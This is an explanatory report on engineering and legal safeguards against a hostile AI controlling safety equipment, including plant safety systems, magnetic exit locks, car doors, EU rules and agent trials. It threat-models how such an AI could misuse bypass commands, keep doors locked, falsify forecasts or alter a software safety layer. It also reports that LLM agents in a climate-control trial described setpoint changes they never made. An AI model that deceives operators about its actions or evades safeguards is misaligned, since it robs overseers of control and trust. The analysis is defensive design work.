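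Engineers have no good way to estimate *q*. They can estimate λ and β from records of similar equipment. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015), for example, bases its values of β on operating experience. Such records show how often equipment has broken, but not how often a party with a reason to do harm would take an opportunity to do it. Engineers who use a failure rate also assume that the future will resemble the past, but an AI could behave well for years and then act differently when its situation changed.

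Testing has the same weakness. For ordinary faults, testing twice as often halves λT/2, because technicians find and repair a stuck valve sooner. A hostile controller could recognise a test and close the valve, then leave it open in an emergency. The formula also assumes that emergencies come at random times, but whoever controls the process can choose when to cause one.

### What the standard asks about separation

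IEC 61511 is the process industries' standard for safety instrumented systems. Ed Marszal, who sits on the US committee that works on it, goes through it clause by clause in a podcast for his consultancy, Kenexis. The company also sells software for managing safety systems.

Clause 11.2.4 covers the usual case, in which the owner doesn't intend to make the ordinary control system meet the standard too. It requires the safety instrumented system (SIS) to be separate and independent, but only "to the extent that the safety integrity of the SIS is not compromised". Its notes allow the two systems to exchange operating information, and also to share devices if the owner can demonstrate that a control system failure won't compromise the safety function. Marszal jokes that the committee was already backpedaling in its first sentence on the subject.

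An owner could instead run everything on a single system that meets the standard throughout. Marszal sees almost no reason to do this, because staff would need formal approval every time they changed a setting.

The standard also limits how much protection owners may credit to the ordinary control system. Kenexis explains that each protective function in it can count for at most a tenfold reduction in risk. Owners may count at most two of these functions in any one accident scenario, and only one if the control system's own failure causes the emergency. A backup controller that takes over when the main one fails doesn't count as independent, because the two share components and can have the same undetected fault.

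These rules limit what a hostile controller could do, but they define independence mainly in terms of the effects of a failure. Marszal says that plants routinely send two kinds of command from the control system to the safety system, resets and bypasses. A bypass temporarily disables a protective function, for instance during maintenance. He warns that an accidental bypass is a dangerous failure. A hostile AI in the control system could use this existing command to withhold protection, and the safety system would be working correctly when it carried out the command.

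Owners can meet the standard with very different layouts. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) describes four. The table's last column is inferred from those descriptions.

| Layout | What the control and safety systems share | What could stop a hostile AI in the control system |
|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | No network, logic unit or engineering workstation | It has no connection through which to send a command |
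| Interfaced | A simple data link | The safety system's limits on which messages it accepts |
| Integrated | A network, and sometimes an engineering workstation | Firewalls and access permissions |
| Common | The logic unit itself | Barriers inside the shared equipment |

The association described air gaps as a legacy approach and integrated systems as increasingly common. Only a few plants used the common layout.

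### The dispute over integration

Integration can save money because a plant that buys both systems as one product needs fewer spare parts, engineering tools and training courses. Operators can see control and safety data on one screen, which makes it easier to notice that a valve hasn't moved when it should have. In an emergency, they are also less likely to make mistakes than if they had to switch between two unfamiliar displays.

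Suppliers argue that safety and control systems can be integrated without sacrificing protection. *Integrated but separate*, published in ABB Review, the magazine of a company that sells integrated systems, describes a safety system that shares a processing unit with the control system. The 61508 Association explains that manufacturers try to preserve independence in such products by using different hardware and software inside the shared equipment, and that outside bodies certify the result. A certified product may well handle common-cause faults better than two systems that a plant's own staff have connected carelessly.

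On the other side, a 2007 Control Global article argued that better performance and self-diagnosis didn't make control systems reliable enough to handle both control and safety. The 61508 Association warns that cyber risk rises with integration, and that the same people may design and maintain both systems. The association isn't neutral, since its members include equipment manufacturers, but they have an interest in both integrated and separate products.

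Automation World's *Triton Attack Highlights Need to Separate Safety and Control* (2018) reports that after Triton, the German manufacturer HIMA repeated its longstanding advice to keep safety and control systems physically separate. HIMA specialises in safety systems, so it profits when plants buy them separately. But the security companies FireEye and Dragos also recommended isolated networks, and so does the FBI, which has no commercial interest in the advice.

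The Saudi plant shows that buying separate equipment isn't enough. Its safety controllers were separate devices, but Jeffries and colleagues found that the owner hadn't properly separated their network. The controllers also had a physical key that staff were supposed to turn to a programming position only to make changes, but someone had left it there while the plant was running. The analysts in Chemical Processing thought it very likely that using the key correctly would have prevented the attack. HIMA's head of research, Alexander Horch, likewise considered poor work processes and organisation the most common weakness.

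Much of the benefit of integration comes from data leaving the safety system, so a plant can keep some of that benefit while blocking incoming commands, which are the main source of danger. The FBI recommends a one-way gateway, a device that lets data out of the safety system but lets nothing in. Operators could still see everything on one screen, but they would have to enter bypasses and resets another way, such as with hardwired switches on a panel. The plant would lose some convenience and most of the savings, since it would still have to buy and maintain two systems.

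A one-way gateway wouldn't protect people from an AI inside the safety system, and it would carry the AI's false readings to the operators' screen.

### Safeguards that take no commands

A relief valve can protect the vessel even if one party controls both systems. In a simple design, a spring holds the valve shut until the gas pushes hard enough to open it. The valve has no wires, so no command can keep it closed.

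Jeffries and colleagues recommend physical protection of this kind. Besides relief valves, they mention containing spilled chemicals with dikes and placing dangerous processes far from people. They also suggest building safety logic from relays, which are electrically operated switches. A relay circuit's wiring determines how it responds to electrical signals, so nobody can reprogram it over a network.

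Plants can check where they need such safeguards by extending layers of protection analysis, a standard method that Jeffries and colleagues recommend in response to Triton. The analyst takes one accident scenario at a time and lists its cause, the protections against it and the harm if they all fail. To allow for a hostile controller, the analyst then does the following:

1. Work out whether a command could produce the cause, for example by opening an inlet valve too far.
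2. Mark every protection that a command could disable. An alarm on the control system's screen belongs here, and so does the operator's response to it, because an operator who sees no alarm won't respond.
3. If a command could cause the accident and disable every protection, add a safeguard that takes no commands, or change the process so that the accident would do less harm.

The table applies the check to four typical hazards. The entries are illustrative.

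| Hazard | Protections that commands could disable | Safeguard that takes no commands |
|---|---|---|
| Too much pressure in a vessel | Alarm, automatic shut-off valve | Spring-loaded relief valve |
| A turbine spinning too fast | Speed control, electronic shutdown | Mechanical overspeed device |
| A tank overflowing | Level alarm, automatic inlet valve | Dike that contains the spill |
| A heater tube overheating after its flow stops | Alarm, automatic fuel cut-off | Flow switch wired through a relay to the fuel valve |

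A rough calculation shows how much the relief valve matters. Suppose a blocked outlet raises the vessel's pressure dangerously once in ten years. The control system fails to correct it one time in 10, the voting safety system fails with probability 0.0007, and the relief valve fails one time in 100. If these failures are independent, the vessel bursts with a frequency of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.0007 × 0.01 per year, or about once in 14 million years. A party that commands the first two systems can raise the pressure whenever it likes and disable both protections. Only the relief valve then remains, so each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of bursting the vessel.

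That figure also assumes the valve is in good condition. According to Kenexis, IEC 61511 notes that process material can plug both relief valves and the safety system's sensors. If the control system also schedules maintenance, a hostile AI could postpone the valve's inspection, so someone else should keep that schedule.

Each mechanical safeguard covers only certain hazards. When liquid stops flowing through a heater tube, the metal can overheat, soften and burst without triggering a relief valve set for high pressure. In an oil refinery, such a tube may contain hydrogen sulfide and flammable gas at very high pressure, so the burst in Kenexis's example could kill people even if the relief valve was working.

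A party that controls the pressure can also raise it until a relief valve opens. If the valve discharges into the open air, the party could use it to release toxic gas near workers. Designers can pipe the discharge to a flare, which burns the gas, or a scrubber, which absorbs it, but that equipment must also work without the suspect controller.

Workers may notice a problem before the process reaches any automatic limit. Jeffries and colleagues advise that, when a safety system isn't fully working, staff should watch the process themselves and be ready to start an emergency shutdown by hand. Designers have to wire the shutdown button directly to the valves, not through the safety controller.

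## Exit doors that must open without the controlling computer

Exit doors can be wired directly, like a plant's shutdown button. When a magnetic lock holds an exit shut, US codes usually require a control at the door that cuts the lock's power. People can then leave even if the computer running the locks commands the door to stay shut.

This rule serves the principle of free egress, which is that a person inside a building should be able to leave without a key, a code or anyone's permission. Prisons, some hospital wards and a few other places are exceptions. A release that no computer controls may still not save someone who can't find it, as shown by powered car doors that have trapped people after crashes. The evidence here comes from building rules and accidents with live equipment, none of which involved AI.

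### The factory fire behind the rule

On 25 March 1911, a fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist Company, a clothing factory in Manhattan, killed 146 people. Most of them worked on the ninth floor, where one of the two stairway doors was locked. According to the prosecutors, the owners kept it locked so that workers had to leave by the other door, where a watchman checked their bags for stolen goods.

New York law already barred factories from locking their doors during working hours. The owners stood trial for manslaughter, but the judge told the jurors to convict only if the owners had known the door was locked at the time, and the jury acquitted them. Two years after the fire, the National Fire Protection Association set up a committee on escape from buildings. Its work grew into NFPA 101, the Life Safety Code.

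A ban on locking doors works only if the person with the key obeys it, so modern codes also regulate the hardware. The International Building Code (IBC) is a model code that becomes law where a state or city adopts it. Under its general rule, reproduced in the International Code Council's *2021 IBC Commentary Normal Locking Arrangements* (2022), a single motion must release every latch and lock on an exit door. A door with an ordinary handle and a separate bolt would break this rule, because people would have to work both.

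### What the code asks of a magnetic lock

A magnetic lock has an electromagnet on the door frame and a steel plate on the door. The door stays shut for as long as current flows, and it may have no latch that a handle could release. Without further safeguards, whoever controls the current can keep people from leaving.

The International Code Council's *2021 IBC Electromagnetic Locks* (2022) gives the conditions for an exit door that a sensor unlocks:

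- A sensor on the inside unlocks the door when someone approaches.
- The door also unlocks if the sensor, the lock or the locking system loses power.
- A manual device near the door unlocks it.
- The building's fire alarm, if it has one, unlocks the door.

The manual device is usually a button. The Minnesota Department of Public Safety says it must be within five feet of the door and 40 to 48 inches above the floor, with a sign reading "PUSH TO EXIT". Pressing the button must cut the power to the lock directly, independently of any other electronics, and the door must then stay unlocked for at least 30 seconds. New York City's code, as published by American Legal Publishing, has nearly identical wording. NFPA 101 is similar. *Electric Locks Should Be Tied Into the Fire System*, from Security Sales & Integration, quotes the 2000 edition on the sensor and notes that this edition also requires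 a mechanical way to cut the lock's power.

The International Code Council explains that the exit button is there in case the control system fails. The same wiring also lets people open the door when a controller is keeping it locked on purpose.

Designers can also build the switch into the door's handle or push bar, so that the normal motion of opening the door cuts the power. According to iDigHardware's *Fire protection system requirements for special locking arrangements* (2026), the fire alarm doesn't have to unlock this type of door. Requiring it to would add little, since using the handle or bar already unlocks the door.

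### One door in four situations

Suppose an office has a magnetic lock with a sensor and a button, and an AI runs the access control system.

| Situation | What unlocks the door | Whether the AI could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal use | The sensor signals the access controller, which cuts the lock's power | Yes |
| Power cut | The magnet loses its current | Only if it controls a backup supply to the lock |
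| Fire | The fire alarm panel releases the lock | Only if the panel's signal passes through the access controller |
| Hostile AI | A person presses the button, which cuts the power directly | No, if the installer wired it correctly |

Installers usually connect the sensor to the access controller, according to Security Sales & Integration. The sensor sends the controller a request, and a relay there disconnects the lock. In normal use, an AI running the controller could therefore keep the door locked by ignoring the request.

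The lock and the controller may have separate power supplies, so a power cut can affect one without the other. DASMA, a trade association of door manufacturers, says the door must also unlock if the controller loses power while the lock still has it. iDigHardware (2010) quotes a warning that when a fire alarm panel has run on batteries for more than 24 hours, the batteries might still have enough voltage to hold the doors locked, but too little for the panel to release them.

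If the fire panel operates a relay in the lock's own power line, the access controller cannot keep the door locked during a fire. If the panel only sends the controller a message, a hostile AI could ignore it, and people would have to use the exit button.

The button needs a timer to keep the door unlocked for 30 seconds, but an electronic timer might depend on the same system that has failed. Security Systems News describes a pneumatic switch that installers use instead, which sets the delay by letting air move slowly past an adjustable valve. The AI can't shorten this delay. When the time runs out, the current returns and the lock can hold again, so people following behind have to keep the door open or press the button again.

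All this assumes that the installer ran the lock's power through the button. If the installer instead connected the button to the controller's request input, it would look the same and work in everyday use. Minnesota requires monthly tests of the sensor and the button, but a test during normal operation wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the controller would unlock the door as usual. A better test would be to command the door to stay locked, cover the sensor and then press the button.

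Free egress makes a building less secure. A thief can also use the exit button, and the International Code Council notes that some of these doors have no mechanical latch to keep outsiders out when the power fails. Building codes allow that risk in ordinary buildings. Aviation regulators made nearly the opposite choice for the cockpit door, and staff at a school in lockdown may not want a fire alarm to release the locks.

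### Delayed exits, secure wards and prisons

The IBC allows some exit doors to open after a delay. Pushing on one for up to three seconds sets off a local alarm and starts a countdown, and the door must open within 15 seconds, or 30 if the local authority approves. Shops use these doors to prevent theft, and some care homes use them to give staff time to reach a resident who is wandering off. The delay ends immediately if the sprinklers or fire detectors activate or if the lock loses power.

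The code prohibits reversing the countdown once it starts, but it doesn't require a separate button that cuts the power. Without that button, a hostile controller might keep the 15 seconds from ever ending if the timer is in the access control software, though it may be unable to affect a timer inside the lock. Even the permitted delay could be fatal in a room that is filling with carbon dioxide.

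Secure hospital wards hold people who might come to harm if they left alone, such as patients with dementia. iDigHardware (2015) describes an arrangement in which a switch at the nurses' station, the fire command center or another approved place must directly cut power to the lock. Patients can't reach the switch, but a nurse can use it to overrule the computer. The International Building Code (IBC) also allows only one such door on a patient's way to an exit. Behavioural health units and wards with systems to prevent the abduction of babies may be exempt from automatic unlocking, so people there could depend entirely on staff during a fire.

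Prisons are an exception to the single-motion rule because prisoners would otherwise walk out. Having the fire alarm unlock the doors would be little better, because a prisoner could start a fire to open them. Staff have to unlock them instead. Where locks work by remote control, the IBC generally requires that even the smallest shift of staff be able to release them within two minutes. It also requires a manual release for staff at each powered door.

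That local release prevents an AI from having complete control, but it may be too slow. Suppose a block has 60 cells and two officers on duty, and opening a cell by hand takes ten seconds. Working separately, the officers need 60 × 10 / 2 = 300 seconds, or five minutes. The remote system might easily meet the two-minute limit, but if the AI running it refused to open the doors, the officers could not meet that limit by hand. A prison that cut its staff because remote unlocking worked so well would make its prisoners more dependent on the AI.

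In an ordinary office, someone who controls the locks can't gain much leverage by threatening to keep people in, provided the people inside know about the exit button. Prisoners and patients on locked wards don't have such a button. Their safety depends on an officer or nurse being present, having a key or a switch that works without the computer, and deciding to use it.

### Car doors that stayed shut after a crash

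In many electric cars, pressing a button signals an electric latch to open the door. The button stops working if a crash cuts the power. Unlike a magnetic lock on an exit, which releases in a power cut, the car's latch stays closed. This is for safety, since people could be thrown onto the road if a door came open in a crash. People inside therefore need a mechanical release as well, but not every door has one.

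The best-known count is 15 deaths, from Bloomberg's *15 People Have Died in Crashes Where Tesla Doors Wouldn’t Open* (2025). They died in a dozen crashes in which a Tesla caught fire and the occupants or rescuers couldn't open its doors, according to Claims Journal's *US to Begin Work on New Car Door Safety Rules* (2026). Jalopnik's *Tesla Door Malfunctions Have Led To 15 Deaths Following Crashes* adds that the count covers ten years and that more than half of the deaths came after November 2024.

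Some of the 15 might have died even if the doors had opened, and a violent crash can jam an ordinary door too. Bloomberg counted only Teslas, so we can't tell from its count whether they are worse than other cars. But Claims Journal reports that in several cases people survived the impact, couldn't get out, and then died or were seriously injured in the fire.

People have also been shut in without a crash. In September 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating about 174,000 Tesla Model Y cars from 2021. Nine owners had complained that the doors wouldn't open, according to NHTSA (2025). Most commonly, a parent had got out to fetch a child from the back seat, or had just put one in, and the outside handles no longer worked. Four owners broke a window. The likely cause was a weak 12-volt battery, and none of the owners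 reported a warning beforehand.

The investigation focused on opening the doors from outside because there was no manual way to do that. An owner could restore power by connecting another 12-volt source to two points on the outside of the car, but few parents are likely to know this or to have the equipment with them. As of early December 2026, NHTSA doesn't appear to have announced an outcome.

### What US regulators decided

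Kevin Clouse, a Tesla owner in Georgia, asked NHTSA to investigate the 2022 Model 3 as well. Fortune (2025) reports that he had been trapped in his car in 2023. The electric controls failed after a head-on collision and the car caught fire. He couldn't find the manual release, climbed into the back and escaped through a rear window, according to *Tesla's electronic doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules* (Kovac, 2026).

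The mechanical release was a lever in front of the window switches on each front door. The lever shown in the owner's manual had no label. The manual explained how to use it but told drivers to do so only when the car had no power or when otherwise necessary, so a driver who followed the instructions might never touch it before an emergency. The back doors had no mechanical release.

NHTSA (2026) denied Clouse's request on 22 July. The only complaint it had found about the hidden release lever, among roughly 179,000 cars, was his. This is weak evidence that the lever is easy to find, because few owners ever need it and anyone who died searching for it couldn't complain. However, NHTSA recorded no deaths for that model year, which doesn't conflict with Bloomberg's count because that covers all Teslas.

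NHTSA also had a legal reason. The federal standard on door latches is meant to keep people from being thrown out in a crash, and it doesn't specify where an emergency release must be or whether it needs a label. The agency instead granted another petition, which called for a "robust and obvious" way out of every car, and agreed to start work on a new rule.

The United States still has no such rule. Michael Brooks, of the Center for Auto Safety, told Bloomberg that he didn't expect carmakers to have to comply with one before 2030. Kovac quotes Peter Kurdock, of another safety group, as saying that some vehicle safety rules had taken as long as 15 years. In May 2026, a House committee approved a bill that would force NHTSA to require accessible mechanical releases inside cars with electronic latches, but neither chamber had passed it by late July.

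### China's mandatory standard

China's regulators approved a mandatory standard for car door handles, GB 48001-2026, on 28 January 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Gasgoo's *Officially Released! Mandatory National Standard for Automotive Door Handles Arrives* (2026). Michigan Public (2026) calls China the first country to require doors that open mechanically from both inside and outside. The requirement covers every door except the tailgate, NetEase reports.

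All About Industries' *China's Authorities Issue Standard for Retractable Vehicle Door Handles* reports that most of the standard's requirements apply to newly approved models from January 2027, and all the requirements apply to them from January 2028. Models that already have approval must comply fully by January 2029. The standard also requires lasting, high-contrast symbols on the inside handles, with instructions next to them. Handles must still open the door after a strength test.

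Cars already on the road are getting a more modest remedy. In August 2026, Tesla and eight other carmakers recalled about 4.27 million electric cars in China, almost 3 million of them Teslas, according to AutoTechInsight's *Tesla, eight carmakers recall 4.27 million EVs in mainland China*. RTHK (2026) reports that the mechanical door releases could be hard to identify after a severe crash and an electrical failure. Tesla's remedy is a warning label and a software update that lowers the windows automatically after a crash.

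The label helps people find a release that works without the computer. Lowering the windows helps those who can't use the release and gives rescuers a way in, but it needs working software and enough power after the impact. It wouldn't protect against a hostile AI that controlled the windows. eWeek's *Tesla, Rivals Recall 4.3M Cars in China* reports that carmakers hadn't told NHTSA of any plans for a similar recall in the United States.

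In October China's industry ministry proposed further checks on unusual designs, saying some carmakers had rushed out new models without enough validation, according to AsiaOne's *China proposes stricter car design, testing rules* (2026). The draft would require carmakers to submit more technical details and test results before a new model could be approved.

### Who can use a manual release

A mechanical lever protects a person only if they can find, reach and operate it. The table lists who may be unable to do so in a car, and what would help them.

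| Person | Why the release didn't help | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| A driver who doesn't know about the lever | It is unlabelled and seldom used | A label, or a handle that people use every day |
| A passenger in the back of a 2022 Model 3 | The back doors have no release | A mechanical handle on every door |
| A small child alone in the car | The child may be unable to reach or work it | A mechanical handle outside |
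| An unconscious driver | The driver can't do anything | A mechanical handle outside |
| A passer-by at a burning car | The release is inside | A mechanical handle outside |

The last row is about a Xiaomi SU7, a Chinese electric car. Chinese state media reported in October 2025 that its driver died after a crash and fire because passers-by couldn't open the doors, according to The National's *Tesla begins record vehicle recall in China over hidden door handles* (2026).

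Building codes deal with some of these problems by specifying the button's height, its distance from the door and the words on its sign. Someone new to the building can probably find it, at least until smoke hides the sign. But the button is on the inside, so a rescuer in the corridor can't reach it. Someone who has collapsed inside can't press it either. In the New York vault, the administrator was conscious but had no release.

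The push bar with a built-in switch has an advantage over the button and the hidden lever because people already use it to open the door every day. They don't have to realize that the computer has failed or turned against them before they try it. A car handle that opened the latch mechanically in normal use would have the same advantage.

A hostile AI that controlled a car could refuse to open the doors while the power was on, but the mechanical handles that China requires would still let passengers out. If the AI kept the car moving at motorway speed, nobody could get out safely even with working handles, so passengers would also need a way to stop the car without the AI.

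## Rules and trials that keep AI out of the safety function

A mechanical door handle protects people from an AI that already controls the door. Regulators and engineers can also act earlier by keeping the AI out of the safety function, which is the protective action and the sensors and logic that trigger it. Long before AI, industrial plants were supposed to separate that function from ordinary control, but the owner of the plant in the Triton attack hadn't done so properly.

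For AI, this separation exists mostly in advice, laws and designs. In the most relevant live trial, language models adjusted a climate control system that nobody's life depended on.

### What security agencies advise

In December 2025, nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice on AI in operational technology (OT), meaning computers that monitor or control physical equipment. They wrote it for owners of critical infrastructure, but their definition of OT includes building management, fire control and physical access control.

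*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led with its Australian counterpart, says that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments." The agencies' reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that it can invent plausible but false information that misleads operators.

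The sentence is strong advice, but it appears in a table of risks and doesn't ban all AI near safety equipment. The same document's examples of AI use include small predictive models inside local controllers, whose tasks include helping to keep a process in a known safe state.

The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Owners should also decide in advance how badly an AI must perform before the equipment goes back to conventional automation or manual operation, and prefer designs that send data out to the AI without giving it a lasting connection back in. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency and a co-author of the advice, adds in its summary that owners should use AI only where the benefits clearly outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025).

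Staff can go back to manual operation only if they still know how to do it. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it, and recommend training them to check the AI's output against other instruments or their own senses. This dependence would also give a hostile AI leverage.

None of this is binding. The document's disclaimer states that it imposes no requirements and that anyone who follows it does so voluntarily.

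The reliability argument will also weaken as models improve, and owners may then feel free to ignore the advice. The risk of a hostile AI is a separate reason for caution that doesn't weaken in the same way, because an AI with bad goals would be better at using safety equipment against people if it made fewer mistakes.

### Usage levels and a hydrogen-leak warning system

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which two international standards bodies published in 2024, gives engineers a more exact way to describe how close an AI is to a safety function. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) explain in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* that the report has six usage levels. At level A1, the AI is part of a safety system and makes automated decisions about what that system does. At level D, the AI is not part of the safety function and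 can't affect it, because designers have separated the two and controlled the AI's behaviour.

The technical report also sorts AI technologies into three classes by how far engineers can develop and review them with existing safety techniques. They can do so fully for class I, partly for class II and not at all for class III. At level D, developers can rely on established safety measures because the protection doesn't depend on the AI. The report only makes recommendations, and a standard on the subject is still in development.

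Flehmig and colleagues designed a level D system for refuelling ships with compressed hydrogen. Hydrogen has no colour or smell and can burn at anything from 4 to 75 percent in air, so a leak in an enclosed space is dangerous. It would work like this:

1. Sensors in the space detect hydrogen. The conventional shutdown system uses their readings, and the AI receives copies.
2. During the first ten seconds of a leak, seven small neural networks estimate how fast the gas is escaping.
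3. A second model forecasts how the gas will spread and how uncertain the forecast is.
4. If the forecast approaches 4 percent, the display advises operators to slow the refuelling, turn on ventilation or start the sprinklers. They decide whether to act.
5. If the sensors themselves measure 4 percent, the conventional system closes the valves and stops the pumps without consulting the AI. Operators can also start the shutdown by hand.

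The researchers trained and tested the models on 22 experiments and 10 simulations of leaks in a channel 5.8 metres long. Nobody has tried the system on a ship. When it had to estimate the leak rate itself, its forecasts were wrong by about 2.5 percentage points of hydrogen on average, which is more than half of the 4 percent limit. That average includes readings far above the limit, so it doesn't show how well the system would warn people when hydrogen is close to the limit. Still, the error may explain why the researchers left the shutdown to conventional logic. They write that models trained on data can't yet reach the low failure rates that safety functions require.

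A hostile AI in this position couldn't block the automatic shutdown, but it could forecast clean air during a leak, so that operators left the ventilation off and saw no reason to start the shutdown early. They would have only the last layer of protection, which is about what they have without the AI, as long as they keep watching the sensors.

### What EU law requires of AI in safety components

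European law is more permissive than level D. The AI Act allows AI inside a safety function but sets conditions for some systems, which it calls high-risk. These include AI that is a safety component of a product, if the product falls under certain EU safety laws and requires a third-party assessment. Makers of high-risk systems must meet requirements in areas such as training data, cybersecurity and quality management.

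The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). All the Act's rules were originally due to apply by August 2027. The new dates are as follows.

| AI system | Which rules apply | When |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that the AI Act lists in its Annex III | The Act's high-risk rules | 2 December 2027 |
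| Safety components of products that remain fully under the Act | The Act's high-risk rules | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety components of machinery | AI requirements that the Commission will add to the Machinery Regulation | The Commission has until August 2028 to write them |

The delay is partly because the technical standards aren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an overview its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the harmonised standards, on quality management.

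Machinery used to be fully covered by the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that lawmakers moved it to a different list, so that a manufacturer should no longer need a separate assessment under the Act. The protection should instead come through the Machinery Regulation. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the change, the Commission must write the Act's high-risk requirements into that regulation.

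In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, a paper for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue that this change leaves a gap in workers' protection. The Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI duties yet, and nobody knows exactly how the Commission will transfer them. Manufacturers can follow standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but a standard can't create a protection that the law lacks. Lawmakers justified the change by saying that two overlapping sets of rules would burden companies without making anyone safer. That may be true once the new requirements exist, but it doesn't justify having neither set in force until then.

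The amended law also defines a safety component more narrowly. An AI fulfils a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The law excludes AI meant solely for purposes such as convenience, automation or better performance. A program that runs a building's ventilation for comfort may therefore escape the high-risk rules even if it can close the smoke dampers. This test works reasonably well for faults in safety equipment, but less well for a hostile AI, which could harm people with any equipment it can control, whatever the provider intended.

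### Language models in charge of a climate system

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (October 2026) report a trial on a real air-handling plant at their institute in South Korea. The plant, which several research groups use every day, supplies very dry air to a test chamber, and its main machines are commercial products. The AI agents could change its setpoints, the target values for the plant's own controller.

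Every command had to pass through separate software called a safety layer. It checked whether the agent was allowed to change that setpoint, whether the value was in range, whether a person had recently changed something, and whether the change was too large or too soon after the last one. If the command passed, the layer sent it to the plant and read the value back. It recorded every command, including those it refused.

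The researchers ran 14 trials, most with GLM-5.2, a large model released for others to run, and the rest with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol. In eight trials, the agent had to make the air leaving the chamber slightly more humid. In the other six, it had to warm the chamber by 0.6°C. The agent could use only one setpoint in each trial. The researchers told the agent its goal but not which setpoint it could use or what the limits were, so it had to learn these from refusals.

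The agents sent 61 commands to the layer, which accepted 36 and refused 25.

| Reason for refusal | Commands |
|---|---|
| The run didn't allow changes to the chilled-water setpoint | 11 |
| The run didn't allow changes to the drying rotor's setpoint | 3 |
| The run didn't allow changes to the fan setpoint | 1 |
| The changes would add up to more than the run's limit | 9 |
| A single change was too large | 1 |

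Most of the refused requests don't suggest recklessness. The plant's documentation recommends adjusting the chilled water together with the supply air, so an agent that had read it had a good reason to try. In the temperature runs, the limit on total changes allowed a rise of about 0.5°C, which was enough to reach the target band but less than the 0.6°C the agent was aiming for. This may explain why one agent kept asking for more until the researchers' software ended the run after five refusals in a row.

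The agents reached the target band in 12 of the 14 runs. All eight humidity runs reached it within 21 minutes of the first accepted command, and four of the six temperature runs did so within 65 minutes. In the two failed runs, the chamber started unusually warm because of other people's experiments, so the target may have been impossible to reach.

### Reports of changes that never happened

In at least four of the 14 runs, the agent reported setpoint changes it hadn't made. In the worst case, it reported five changes over 3 hours and 10 minutes without sending a command, and for four of them it gave values it had supposedly read back from the plant. It twice saw that the setpoint hadn't changed and attributed this to the plant.

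Joo and Kim also had two AI models check the agents' factual claims against the evidence available at the time. Between 24 and 68 percent of GLM-5.2's claims in a run were unsupported, compared with 4 to 19 percent for gpt-5.6-sol, which took a reading from the plant before every answer. An unsupported claim can still be true. One of the two judges was gpt-5.6-sol itself, but the other judge's scores followed nearly the same pattern across runs.

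The safety layer kept an accurate record throughout, so the researchers could tell what had happened. An operator who had only the agent's messages would have believed the agent was adjusting the plant for those three hours. The researchers conclude that the layer's log, not the agent's account, should be the record of what an agent did.

Like a hardwired interlock, the layer can block a harmful command but can't issue a needed one that was never sent. An agent that claims to act but does nothing wastes a few hours when it runs a climate system. If it were responsible for starting smoke-control fans, it would leave people without protection while falsely reporting that it had started them.

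### Why a hostile agent would be a harder test

The trial did not test how the layer would cope with an agent that wanted to do harm. Its agents had an ordinary goal and no reason to oppose anyone, unlike the models in Anthropic's simulation of the emergency call. The layer was good at refusing their clumsy or overambitious requests, but a hostile agent could look for harmful commands that the layer permits, as it could with the Therac-25's interlocks.

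A hostile agent could also attack the software layer itself. Every setpoint change during the runs went through this software, but the agents weren't trying to get around it. An agent that could run code on the same computer might be able to alter the limits or the log, but no code could alter a hardwired interlock.

Fourteen runs on one plant is a small sample, even for a test of honest agents. But the trial does include a formal layer between the model and the equipment, which the prototypes reviewed by Neubauer and colleagues lacked.

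### Limits outside the model at a research facility

Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States have deployed AI agents on instruments at its X-ray source. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026), they advise treating such an agent as "a fallible operator rather than as a safety controller." Written instructions can state the limits but can't enforce them, because the model may misread or ignore the instructions.

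Du and colleagues therefore want limits on speed, movement and radiation exposure to be set in the instrument's built-in software or control system wherever possible, so that a request outside those limits fails before it reaches the hardware. Existing machine-protection systems should keep final authority, a human operator should be able to override the agent immediately, and any irreversible action should require a person's approval.

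They also recommend a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. It lets the agent read only selected values and change only those its task requires. Because the gateway runs outside the agent's computer, rewriting the agent's code can't remove these limits. This would fix part of the weakness in a software layer like the Korean one, as long as the agent can't also log in to the gateway.

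Both this advice and the security agencies' guidance keep people in charge, but they differ in how much the AI may do. The agencies discourage active control without a person in the loop. Du and colleagues would let agents carry out routine procedures by themselves within enforced limits, and reserve human approval for serious actions. Their approach is more practical where an instrument needs hundreds of small adjustments, since a person who has to approve all of them will soon approve them without looking. But safety then depends more on whoever sets the limits. The paper bases its recommendations on experience and doesn't test the safeguards against an agent that tries to defeat them.

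### A stop button that anyone may press

Limits in software don't give people in the room a way to intervene themselves. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, treats the red button beside an escalator as the simplest kind of legal power to stop a machine. Anyone present may press it, without expertise or permission.

An escalator's stop button can fail because nobody presses it in an emergency, or because somebody presses it for no reason and the sudden stop injures riders. In February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked button before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later.

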